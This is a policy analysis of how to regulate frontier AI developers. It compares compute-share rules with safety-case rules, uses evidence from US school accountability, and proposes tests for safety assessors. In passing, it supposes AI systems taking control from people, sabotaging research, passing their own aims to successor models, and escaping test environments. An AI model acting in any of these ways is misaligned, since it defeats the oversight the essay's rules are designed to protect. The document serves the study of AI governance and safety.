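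| Either-or | 44% | 2.5% |
| Both-and | 6% | 32.5% |

The waiver and the substitute fallback are either-or rules, and the standing minimum is a both-and rule. Neither kind keeps the strengths of both tests. An either-or rule stops fewer safe developers than either test alone, but it also stops fewer unsafe ones. A both-and rule stops more unsafe developers than either test alone, but also more safe ones.

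Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of safe and unsafe developers who apply. If 60 unsafe developers and 40 safe ones apply, the same mix as in the earlier example of 100 safety cases, the outcome test alone would pass 12 unsafe developers and hold up 4 safe ones. Adding the effort test as an alternative route would pass about 14 more unsafe developers and free 3 safe ones. That makes sense only if holding up a safe developer does nearly five times as much harm as passing an unsafe one, which is hard to believe when passing an unsafe one could lead to a catastrophe. Adding the effort test as a second requirement instead would stop about 8 more unsafe developers and hold up 9 more safe ones.

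If only 5 of the 100 developers were unsafe, the both-and rule would look much worse, holding up about 30 more safe developers for each additional unsafe one it stopped. A regulator that expects most developers to be safe therefore needs to be confident that the possible harm is large enough to justify a second requirement.

The effort test probably passes more than the assumed 30% of unsafe developers. It checks whether a developer did the work, so an unsafe developer that is willing to spend 200 units can pass it honestly and still be unsafe. If the test passed 90% of unsafe developers, the either-or rule would pass 92% of them and the both-and rule 18%. An either-or rule never stops more unsafe developers than its weaker test would alone, while a both-and rule still stops everyone who fails the stronger test, even if the other test is nearly useless.

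A legislature could get much of the both-and result by requiring a stricter assessor. The strict assessor in the earlier table accepted 60% of sound cases and 5% of unsound ones. The both-and rule is only slightly better, passing 67.5% of safe developers and 6% of unsafe ones. The second test is worth adding if it catches unsafe developers that the first one misses.

### When one weakness defeats both tests

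Independence is a generous assumption. Let *a* be the share of unsafe developers that pass the effort test, *b* the share that pass the outcome test and *j* the share that pass both. Then

either-or pass rate = *a* + *b* − *j*, and both-and pass rate = *j*.

The two pass rates always add up to *a* + *b*, which is 50% here. Anything that makes the same developers pass both tests therefore improves the either-or rule and weakens the both-and rule by the same amount.

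| How the errors are related | *j* | Either-or | Both-and |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe developer passes both tests | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Independent | 6% | 44% | 6% |
| A shared weakness in 10% of unsafe developers | 12% | 38% | 12% |
| Every unsafe developer that passes the outcome test also passes the effort test | 20% | 30% | 20% |

In the last row, the both-and rule stops no more unsafe developers than the outcome test alone. It still holds up at least 25% of safe developers, compared with 10% under the outcome test, so the second requirement only does harm. The third row assumes the same kind of undetectable flaw as the earlier example of two assessors, and even that doubles the share of unsafe developers that pass the both-and rule.

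Both tests could easily share a weakness, because much of their evidence would come from the same place. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in a set of experiments, and the developer leaves those experiments out of its compute log. The auditor then misses some capabilities work, and the assessor never learns about the dangerous behavior. If the auditor and the assessor both use the same AI model for their first reading, it will probably make the same mistakes for both.

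Separate staff, tools and access to the developer's records would reduce the overlap. They would also roughly double the burden on the government and on the developer, which would have to answer the same questions twice.

The first row describes the opposite case. A developer with a limited budget for looking compliant might concentrate on one test and neglect the other. This makes sense under an either-or rule, so the rule encourages the pattern of errors that weakens it most.

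Comply-or-explain rules can be more lenient still. If nobody judges the explanations, every developer can pass the either-or rule by submitting one, however good the effort test is. If a regulator rejects 60% of bad explanations, the other 40% still pass, and 58% of unsafe developers could get through on either an explanation or the effort test. These are the shares that could pass without being safe. Some developers would do the work anyway, as most British companies followed their governance code.

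### The argument for letting developers choose

The calculation so far assumes that developers take both tests and wait for the results, but in practice they would choose a route. Economists have a good argument for letting them choose, which Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole set out in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In the paper, a government pays a company to carry out a project. The government can see the final cost, but not whether the project was naturally cheap for that company or its managers worked hard to keep the cost down.

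A company paid a fixed price has a strong reason to economise, because it keeps whatever it saves. But the government has to set the price high enough to cover an inefficient company's costs, so an efficient company makes a large profit at public expense. Repaying whatever the company spends avoids the excess profit but removes the reason to economise.

Laffont and Tirole showed that the government can do better by offering companies a menu of contracts. Efficient companies choose something close to a fixed price, while less efficient ones choose to share their costs with the government, and these choices reveal what the companies know. The government has to set the terms so that efficient companies don't pretend to need the cost-sharing contract, which means accepting less cost-cutting from the companies that take it.

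An either-or safety rule could work in a similar way. For example, two developers might each need 120 extra units of compute to meet the effort floor. Developer A makes models of limited ability and could both make them safe and prove it with 60 extra units. Developer B could make its models safe with 120 extra units, but proving it would take another 150 because they are hard to test.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Total |
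|---|---|---|---|
| Effort floor only | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Safety case only | 60 | 270 | 330 |
| Choice of either | 60 | 120 | 180 |

The choice saves compute, and the regulator does not have to find out how individual developers differ. This is an advantage over a uniform rule when developers vary widely and know their own work much better than officials do.

Now add developer C, which needs 270 extra units of work to be safe. It also chooses the floor, does 120 and stops. B and C make the same choice, so the regulator can't tell them apart. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government gets its project under every contract and is uncertain only about the cost. Here the regulator doesn't know whether the developer has delivered safety at all.

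Choice therefore helps only if each route makes the developers that take it safe enough and costs less to pass honestly than to fake. Suppose the outcome test is the only route, and developer A can pass it either by spending 60 units to make its models safe or by spending 100 on a convincing but unsound safety case, counting deposits and the risk of penalties. A will make its models safe. If the legislature then adds an effort route that A can fake for 40 units by relabelling its ordinary research, A will fake it. Developers are then choosing the weaker test instead of the route they can honestly pass at the lowest cost.

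Making the safety case harder to fake would not bring A back, because A no longer fakes it. The regulator instead has to raise the cost of faking effort above 60 units for A and above 120 for B. Similarly, banks with more to gain from using their own risk models understated their risks more.

A legislature might try to limit the damage by making developers choose one test in advance, with no second attempt. If developers knew only the average error rates, unsafe ones would choose the effort test and 30% would pass, while safe ones would choose the outcome test and 10% would fail. The outcome test alone would also fail 10% of safe developers but would pass only 20% of unsafe ones, so offering the choice reduces accuracy and could be justified only by the compute it saves. Unsafe developers that know their own weak points would do better than average, and their pass rate could return to 44%.

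### Two routes to a pass in American schools

Researchers have measured a second route in US school accountability. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, states set targets for the share of pupils scoring "proficient" in reading and mathematics, rising to 100% by 2014. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced growing penalties, eventually including possible closure, if they repeatedly missed a target.

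The main test was a severe both-and rule that required each large enough group of pupils, such as those with disabilities or from poor families, to meet the same targets as the whole school. Linn (2005), in *Conflicting Demands of No Child Left Behind and State Systems*, counted up to 33 separate hurdles for a large, diverse school, compared with five for a school with no such groups. If a school had a 98% chance of clearing each hurdle and the results were independent, it would have a 90% chance of clearing all five but only a 51% chance of clearing all 33.

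The real differences were larger. In Massachusetts in 2002–03, 9% of schools with one counted group failed, compared with 87% of those with six or seven. Diverse schools also tended to have lower scores, so the number of requirements does not explain the whole gap. But some failures were clearly the kind a both-and rule produces. A middle school in Westport, Connecticut, whose scores were often among the state's highest, failed because the number of pupils in its disabled group who took the test was one short of the requirement.

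The law's *safe harbor* gave schools another way to pass. A group that missed its target still counted as successful if the share of its pupils below proficiency fell by a tenth in a year and the group improved on another measure, such as attendance. The Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)* gives the example of a group with 30% of its pupils proficient and a target of 65%. To use the safe harbor, the group had to reach 37%, because a tenth of the 70% who were not proficient is seven points.

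Porter, Linn and Trimble (2005) found in *The Effects of State Decisions About NCLB Adequate Yearly Progress Targets*, using Kentucky data from 2003 and 2004, that the details of such rules made a large difference to how many schools passed. They examined choices such as how fast targets rose and the minimum size for a group to count.

For the effect of the safe harbor itself, Lee (2004), in *How Feasible is Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)?*, applied the law's rules to eighth-grade mathematics scores from the 1990s, before the law existed. The figures for Kentucky show the share of schools that would have passed under different rules:

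| Rule | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for all pupils | 66.1% | 35.9% | 10.3% |
| The same, using a three-year average whenever it helped | 69.5% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Target for low-income pupils | 31.9% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the safe harbor | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

In Kentucky, the safe harbor added less than five points to the pass rate in the second year and almost 26 in the sixth. By then, nearly nine in ten of the schools that met the low-income target would have done so only through the safe harbor. The effect was much smaller in Maine, where scores rose by about one point a year instead of Kentucky's three. There, the safe harbor raised the fourth-year pass rate only from 0.5% to 2.4%.

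These simulations rest on some rough assumptions. Schools had not published separate results for poor pupils, so Lee estimated them by assuming a constant gap between poor pupils and the rest, which was 17 points in Kentucky. The simulation also left out the requirement to improve on another measure, which probably exaggerates the effect. The schools had not yet faced the law's penalties, which might have changed how they taught.

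Few real schools used the safe harbor at first. Linn reports that it allowed about 1% of the roughly 780 Pennsylvania schools that had missed a target in 2002–03 to pass. In Massachusetts, 44 of the 884 schools that passed did so through the safe harbor. Those 44 were smaller than average, and small schools' results vary more from year to year. Some may have passed because they had a lucky year, which is how a second chance produces false passes in the model above.

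Use of the safe harbor grew as the main target rose. In *Improving School Accountability in California*, Larsen, Lipscomb and Jaquet (2011) explain that a school with 20% of its pupils proficient needed a gain of eight points to use the safe harbor, but a school with 60% proficient needed only four. The main target kept climbing towards 100%, so the safe harbor became the easier route. They projected that between a tenth and a third of California's school districts would meet their proficiency targets in 2014, all of them through the safe harbor.

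The best evidence suggests that the second route was poor at picking out good schools. Polikoff and Wrabel (2013), in *When is 100% not 100%?*, studied California schools from 2005 to 2011 and found no evidence that those using the safe harbor meaningfully outperformed schools that failed, soon afterwards or in the long run. A one-year improvement was apparently not much of a sign of quality. The target had become nearly impossible to meet, so the failing schools were not necessarily bad. The finding therefore counts more against using the safe harbor to tell schools apart than against letting schools pass.

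Education officials could discover this because thousands of schools reported comparable scores every year. An AI regulator would have no such scores and could keep a useless second route for years without noticing.

### Loopholes that exist only in combinations

Each test has weaknesses, and combining them creates new ones. A developer can move between the tests, count the same work toward both, or push for changes to whichever one is easier to weaken.

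Suppose an unsafe developer must pass every year for three years, and its results are independent from year to year. Its chance of passing all three years is 0.8% if it can use only the outcome test, but 8.5% if it can use whichever route works each year. It can also plan when to switch routes. In a year when its newest model is fairly harmless, it can win a waiver and shrink its safety team, then return to the effort floor when it trains a dangerous model that would never pass the outcome test.

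A rule could require a developer that changes route to pass both tests in the year of the change. An unsafe developer's chance of getting through that year would fall to 6%. The rule would also burden developers that switch for good reasons. A safe developer would face a 32.5% chance of being held up that year, and a developer moving from the floor to a waiver would wait a year for its saving of 120 units.

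An appeals procedure could undo the remedy. Lee's simulation used a three-year average, and Scott Marion, who co-chaired a study group on the law, told Lee that schools should not be able to use the average only when it helps them. But Marion's group had suggested letting schools appeal when earlier years dragged their average down, which he conceded was "sort of like picking and choosing". An AI regulator could avoid this by listing in advance the acceptable reasons for a switch, but it would then have to refuse some good reasons that nobody had thought of.

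**Counting the safety case as effort** means that filing one requires no extra effort under a waiver, as the earlier calculation showed. Under a standing minimum, it can make the minimum ineffective. If the example developer prepares a 30-unit case for each of its five systems, the cases take 150 units. Adding the 80 units it would spend anyway gives 230, so a minimum of 200 requires nothing extra.

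The compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose would not separate this work automatically, because they group evaluations with coding agents and some training compute under a company's internal use of its models. A statute could require each safety case to list the logged jobs it relies on, and the auditor could exclude those jobs when checking whether the developer met the floor. But developers would then lose credit for the tests that matter most to the assessor, and some might leave an informative test out of the case to keep the credit. Allowing 20 of the 30 units to count, for example, would reduce this problem, but filing would then be worthwhile at about an 8% chance of acceptance, down from 25%.

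A developer that has met the floor by spending 200 units will naturally cite that spending as evidence in its safety case. If this sways the assessor, the outcome test becomes partly a second effort test. Suppose the assessor accepts 40% of the unsafe developers that met the floor and still accepts 20% of the others. The both-and rule then passes 12% of unsafe developers instead of 6%. The either-or rule still passes 44%, because all the developers the assessor newly accepts by mistake had already passed on effort. A standing minimum therefore needs more protection against this effect than a waiver does.

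As a remedy, the rule could bar a developer from citing its total safety spending or its compliance with the floor in its safety case. The developer could still report how thoroughly it searched for a particular hazard, what it found and what it changed, because the amount of searching is sometimes evidence of safety. A team that looked for a dangerous ability for six months and found nothing has learned more than a team that looked for a day. Assessors would have to edit or return cases that included the barred information, and they probably could not avoid knowing that a large company had met its floor.

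**Weakening the softer test.** Under an either-or rule, lobbyists need to weaken only one of the two tests. Developers could, for example, persuade officials to accept a looser definition of safety work. If that raised the effort test's pass rate for unsafe developers from 30% to 60%, the either-or rule would pass 68% of them instead of 44%, and the both-and rule would pass 12% instead of 6%.

Such a change can look technical, as it did in Louisiana's schools. States could allow for chance in small groups by passing a group whose score was close enough to the target, and federal rules let them make a modest allowance of this kind in the safe harbor. Louisiana used a far larger one until 2005. *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* (Davidson, Reback and colleagues, 2013) reports that in mathematics in 2003, this allowance passed more than 62% of the groups of poor pupils that would otherwise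 have failed, and 90% of such groups of disabled pupils. One New Orleans school passed for improvement even though the share of its fourth graders proficient in English fell from 20% to 16.1%. The safe harbor should have required 28%, but the allowance lowered that to 7%.

Both-and rules also come under pressure, usually to remove a hurdle. Linn cites an October 2004 count of 47 states that had asked to change their plans. Eleven changed the minimum size at which a group counted, and raising that minimum excludes some groups from the test. Texas went further in 2003. After federal officials refused its request to phase in a limit on alternative tests for disabled pupils, it granted appeals from 1,718 schools that had failed because of the limit. Davidson and colleagues report that this kept 22% of the state's schools from failing.

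A legislature could require the regulator, before changing either test, to publish an estimate of how many more or fewer developers would pass the combined rule. Any change that would raise the number substantially would need a vote. This requirement would have exposed the effect of Louisiana's allowance immediately, because officials could have applied the allowance to the previous year's scores. An AI regulator would have only a handful of past cases, so its estimates would be rough. The procedure would also delay corrections to a test that was wrongly holding up safe developers.

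One test can also become easier to meet than the other without any lobbying, as the safe harbor did in California. Developers will gradually shift towards the effort floor if it stays at 20% while assessors demand more evidence for more capable models, and towards safety cases if the floor rises each year while the standard for safety cases stays the same. The regulator can review both tests on the same date and tighten them together, but it would have to guess how much to tighten each one to keep them equally demanding, and then watch which route developers choose.

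## Fixed compute shares first, safety cases later

A regulator can also apply an effort rule first and an outcome rule later. It can set simple compute limits now, while nobody judges safety cases well, and switch to safety cases once assessors have shown they can judge them well. Because the regulator decides when to switch, developers can't pick the easier of the two tests, though they will argue about the date of the switch.

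Lifland distinguishes three kinds of pacing. *Unconditional pacing* applies the same restriction whatever happens, such as a 10% cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research. *Conditional pacing* restricts a company only when something triggers it, such as a bad risk assessment or a model above a set capability level, so it may bind only some companies, or bind a company only in some weeks. *Quasi-conditional pacing* falls between the two. Officials adjust the restriction as they learn more, but don't announce in advance what would lead them to change it.

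### Four options, from a pause to a risk ceiling

The AI Futures Project published the fullest plan of this kind in August 2026. Its staff had spent about a week on the ideas and called them tentative. They described four options and suggested starting with the simplest, but choosing only one of the middle two.

The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Companies could still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run existing models, but they could not train new ones. The project sees this as a stopgap and might skip it if dangerous capabilities were far enough away.

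The second option sets two minimum shares. About 70% of a company's compute would serve outside customers, and about 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes. Together, these minimums leave at most 5% for capability research, or 50 of the 1,000 units in the running example. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a friendly firm could produce training data as a "customer" and sell it back to the company.

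The third option lets companies use a model for AI research only after some time has passed since it finished training, perhaps nine months. Compared with the minimum shares, this allows faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The limit slows progress most if AI starts to improve itself quickly, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object.

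The project advised against combining the second and third options. By November, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post (elifland and romeo, 2026), favoured using both a compute cap and a limit on models, if politics allowed. The cap would slow research immediately, and the limit on models would have more effect later.

The last option is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company's operations will create over an upcoming period. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and forbid companies from exceeding about 1% a month. The project considered this the ideal system but the hardest to run well.

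### Publication instead of classification

Enforcing the 25% share would normally require auditors to separate safety research from capability research, which they find hard. The AI Futures Project wants them to check instead whether the company has published the work, which is easier. A company that used this compute for capability research would then have to share its discoveries with every competitor, and outsiders could spot obvious abuses.

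The company could still have a reason to misuse this compute. It has to set aside the 25% either way, so it gives up nothing extra by using it for capability research. If published capability research still helped its own products a little, and published safety research didn't help them at all, it might choose the capability research. Publication removes the advantage over rivals, but it also lets every company build on the result, which speeds up the capability progress that pacing is meant to slow.

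The project's main protection against this is to start with a share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the share towards 25% only after adjusting the publication rules until they produced safety progress without too much capability progress. In its modelling, the project assumed that a 25% safety share would still advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly.

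If companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best code out of the experiments, and researchers would learn less from the results about the systems people actually use. The project would therefore require companies to publish all results and most code, with exceptions agreed in advance for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was published.

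The project also seriously considers a version without publication. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights, and the government would adjust the floor accordingly. This version brings back the classification problem but lets safety researchers work on a company's real systems.

### Where the 1% comes from

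The risk ceiling is based on a worked example about the period between AI fully automating coding and AI outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's illustrative assessors expect this period to last 18 months if companies go at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. They think safety cases could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

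With three frontier companies, 18 months contain 54 company-months. If each carries a risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them has to be 60%:

(1 − *r*)⁵⁴ = 0.60, so *r* ≈ 0.94%.

The same calculation for a 75% chance of disaster gives each company a monthly risk of about 2.5%, so the ceiling would cut that risk by roughly three-fifths. The project expects less risk early in the period and more towards the end, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average.

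However, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the rule is supposed to slow companies down. If they took 30 months and each ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would be about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require a monthly ceiling of 0.57%. A government could avoid this problem by limiting total risk and dividing the remaining allowance among the remaining months.

The project admits that even a 1% chance is enormous. It notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% chance spread evenly over a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

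### What shares and safety cases each achieve

The AI Futures Project rates well-run safety cases above constant shares. A constant share provides most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research.

Safety cases can also reward improvements other than going slower. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, the company should withdraw that model and fix the problem. A risk ceiling gives it a reason to do so, but a compute share gives it no credit. A risk ceiling also gives companies a reason to choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or to give a named person the authority to shut off a risky model. Companies might even agree on a method that was ten times less efficient but safer, because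 it would lower each company's assessed risk.

However, the project lists several weaknesses of safety cases. Companies will press assessors to find their systems safe, and a poorly run scheme could displace rules that are harder to game. A hostile government could also reject the safety cases of a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the judgment was biased. By contrast, a fixed compute share applies equally to every company, and someone can later check whether an official ignored a breach.

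Frequent risk assessments also focus on near-term danger, so they may give companies too little reason to fund research that takes years to produce results. They may also miss harm that begins outside the company, for example when thieves copy a model that was safe inside it. These last two problems would remain even if the assessors judged every case correctly.

### Gan's case for starting early

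Gan built a model around the project's worked example. At full speed, one company takes 18 months to get from the first milestone to the second, with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months, and the most advanced AI model makes capability research ten times as fast as at the start. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

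Half of the company's initial safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety, so quadrupling that share doubles this part of the learning. The regulator may reduce the services customers would otherwise receive during the 18 months by up to 11.5%, or about two months' worth. No capability may arrive more than a year late.

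The table shows the chance of catastrophe when the extra safety compute comes entirely from customers, so that capabilities arrive on the original dates.

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the rise in capability, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps, starting above a third and reaching 5% halfway | 51.0% |

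If the chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-step rule reduces it to 14%. One well-timed change achieves nearly as much as twelve, which matters to anyone writing the rule into law.

These figures do not independently support the AI Futures Project, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, figures from the project's worked example. The model's results follow from that judgment and cannot test it. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the shares, and that the danger ends at the second milestone.

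To study early commitment, Gan tried 13 versions of how safety research might work and had the regulator choose constant compute shares before learning which was true. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capabilities, the choice came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant shares tested. In the other three, it fell short by up to 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees. Safety work speeds up progress in those three versions, so the rule burdens customers less than expected, and a regulator that knew this would have required more safety work.

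The timing of safety compute matters more than choosing exactly the right constant share. The twelve-step rule beats the best feasible constant share by 6.7 points, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which would raise the safety share from 5% to 25% and prefer to gain time late.

The disagreement is partly about how productive safety research becomes. Gan's baseline holds that productivity constant, while the project expects more capable AI to raise it a lot. For Gan's result to reverse, productivity would have to rise at least 3.2-fold between the two milestones. A rise of that size is plausible, since Gan's model allows capability research to speed up tenfold.

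The two plans fit together if the low share comes before the first milestone. The project wants to start a pilot of 5% to 20% right away, and its members' median forecasts for the first milestone range from 2027 to 2030. A government could use that time to fix the publication rules and have the full share ready when coding is automated. ptd's suggested trigger, a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, would come very late by this standard, since ptd cites an estimate of 210 for the second milestone.

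Gan also asks where the safety compute should come from. If capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, a developer gives up less by slowing that research than by serving customers less, regardless of how much compute customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%, but the figure gives some support to rules that cut capability research.

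### The dispute over safety-case-based pacing

In August, the AI Futures Project called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. On November 30, its blog published a much more sceptical post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. In it, Westover (2026) objects to a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it cannot convince them. Lifland commented on a draft and later cited the post in arguing against Amodei.

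The change is smaller than it looks, since the August plan also put the risk ceiling last and warned that it needed preparation. But Westover would now like governments to eventually make broad judgments about how fast AI should advance, using risk assessments as one input instead of as the rule.

Westover mainly argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on judgments without firm principles while companies pressed them to let progress continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

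Westover also argues that blocking deployments doesn't address other dangers, such as spies stealing a company's methods even if it never releases the model. Waiting to stop until danger is near assumes that a company can stop as quickly as it expects to, and it makes a promise to stop less believable. A company that slows down now visibly gives something up, which could help persuade rivals and other countries to follow.

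Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes the related point that a promise to pause if certain conditions hold requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do, even though such a promise may look easier to obtain than a pause. Irving is discussing evidence about how rivals would respond, but evidence about whether a model is safe is often just as ambiguous.

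According to Lifland, Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds when their safety and security have not kept up. In the second essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and that the right choices can make it "very small". He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

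If Amodei is right about how much choices matter, a fixed compute share is much less effective than it could be. It holds back a careful company as much as a careless one and gives neither a reason to become safer. A rule that blocks only models whose safety has fallen behind would reward the careful company by letting it continue. Amodei's version also covers training and internal use, not just commercial release, and takes security into account, so it avoids some of Westover's objections about theft and slowing down too late.

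The objection about judgment still applies here. An assessor has to measure safety to know whether it has kept up, and the evidence so far on how well people and models judge AI safety favours Westover's view. But Westover concedes that safety cases could also err the other way and hold back AI for too long.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Amodei supports a waiting period that would apply to every significantly more capable model, which is close to unconditional pacing. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models despite the "many huge problems" with such a power. They disagree about which rule to rely on most now, and the answer depends on three factual questions.

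One question is how long it will take to learn to build superhuman AI safely. Lifland expects it to take many years of slower progress and does not believe companies are only a year or two away, even with AI helping. Amodei gives no timetable in the passages Lifland disputes, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice will be enough. A useful test would be whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next without major changes.

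The second question is whether assessors can recognise a dangerous model before it does harm. Unlike most questions about superhuman AI, this is one regulators can partly answer now, by giving assessors safety cases with known flaws and checking whether they find them.

The third is how long the United States can slow down alone. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that domestic rules could make the risk very small, but thinks only an international agreement could provide enough time. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months in August, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and Parrack argues that this advantage will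 increasingly speed up American progress as AI does more of the research.

### How much time a cap would buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid AI self-improvement) by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to set up a more durable system.

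Roughly estimated with Gan's equations, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 15% at the first milestone would mean the second arrives after about 25 months instead of 18. The delay is seven months rather than twelve, but Dean and Larsen's cap starts earlier and so has longer to work. Cutting the share to 5%, as in the August plan, would lengthen the period to about 33 months, or about 28 if safety work advanced capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research.

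These delays are short compared with the years Lifland thinks necessary, so a government that began with fixed compute shares would have perhaps a year to find out whether safety cases work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version of pacing if nobody works out the details beforehand. The details still to be worked out include how to move from shares to safety cases.

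### When safety cases should take over

The decision depends on how likely the assessors are to be good. Let *q* be the regulator's confidence that they are. Suppose that good assessors hold each company's monthly risk at 1%, while bad ones approve everything and let it return to the full-speed figure of 2.5%. If shares hold it at *s*, switching lowers the expected risk when

*q* > (2.5% − *s*) / 1.5%.

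The regulator needs less confidence if it can detect bad assessors and restore the fixed compute shares. The last column below assumes that it does this after three months, while good assessors keep the risk down for a year. The share figures are illustrative.

| Monthly risk under shares | Confidence needed if the switch is permanent | Confidence needed if shares can return after three months |
|---|---|---|
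| 1.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 1.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 2.0% | 33% | 11% |

The better fixed compute shares work, the longer the regulator should keep them before moving to safety cases. A reliable way to return to fixed shares if safety cases fail is almost as valuable as better assessors, but it only helps if the regulator notices the failure.

A period without a catastrophe would prove very little. To show with 95% confidence that the monthly risk is below 1%, the assessors would need about 300 company-months without one. With three companies, that takes more than eight years. They would have to demonstrate their judgment on smaller and more frequent events:

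| What the assessors have to demonstrate | A possible test |
|---|---|
| They catch bad cases | They reject 29 planted cases with hidden flaws in a row, which supports a false-acceptance rate of 10% or less |
| They don't simply reject everything | They accept nine in ten cases for weak older models with long, harmless records |
| Their results don't depend on who does the work | Two separate teams put a company on the same side of the risk ceiling nine times in ten |
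| Their forecasts are accurate | The number of lesser incidents, such as models escaping from test environments, is close to their prediction |
| They can resist pressure | They have rejected a real case that a company badly wanted approved, and the company complied |

Assessors should fail the forecasting test if they predicted ten incidents in a quarter and 17 or more occurred. If the forecast were right and the incidents were independent, chance would produce that many less than 3% of the time. Someone other than the companies would have to count the incidents. A separate office should also write the planted cases and mark the results, so that the assessors don't certify themselves.

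Testing for 10% is a compromise, because testing for 5% would take about 60 planted cases, which would be hard to fit into the extra year a cap might provide. Even a perfect score would apply only to flaws that the people planting them could think of.

A trial with nothing at stake would also be too easy for the assessors, because companies would have little reason to disguise weak cases. The regulator could start with a small reward, such as letting a company with an accepted case raise its capability research from 5% of compute to 10%, then to 20% if its case and the assessors' forecasts held up for six months. This would test the assessors under real pressure while the shares still limited the harm from a mistake.

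Safety cases should replace only the limit on capability research. The compute share for published safety research should stay, because the AI Futures Project itself doubts that risk assessments would encourage long-run work. Companies should keep making verified compute disclosures so that the regulator can restore the limits within weeks.

Some failures should bring the shares back for one company:

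- an incident that its accepted safety case had treated as practically impossible
- a new model or use outside the scope of the case
- false evidence, or test results that the company withheld

Others should bring them back for every company, because they cast doubt on the assessors:

- an accepted planted case
- forecasts that fail two quarters in a row
- a backlog that makes the assessors miss their deadlines

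The law should make these triggers automatic. If officials had to judge each time whether the evidence was serious enough, they would face the same ambiguity that Irving expects to stop companies from pausing. Automatic triggers will sometimes restore the shares after a harmless error, so the company or assessors should be able to earn another trial within a few months. Restoring the shares after a single accepted planted case is strict when the assessors' true error rate may be 10%, but if the regulator stops planting cases after the switch, it will have no routine way to notice if their standards slip.

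The assessors may still be failing these tests when China catches up. The AI Futures Project would then relax the risk target, and Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Neither change would make the assessors better at judging safety. A government in that position could raise every company's share of compute for capability research in the same small steps, without claiming that anyone had shown the models to be safe.
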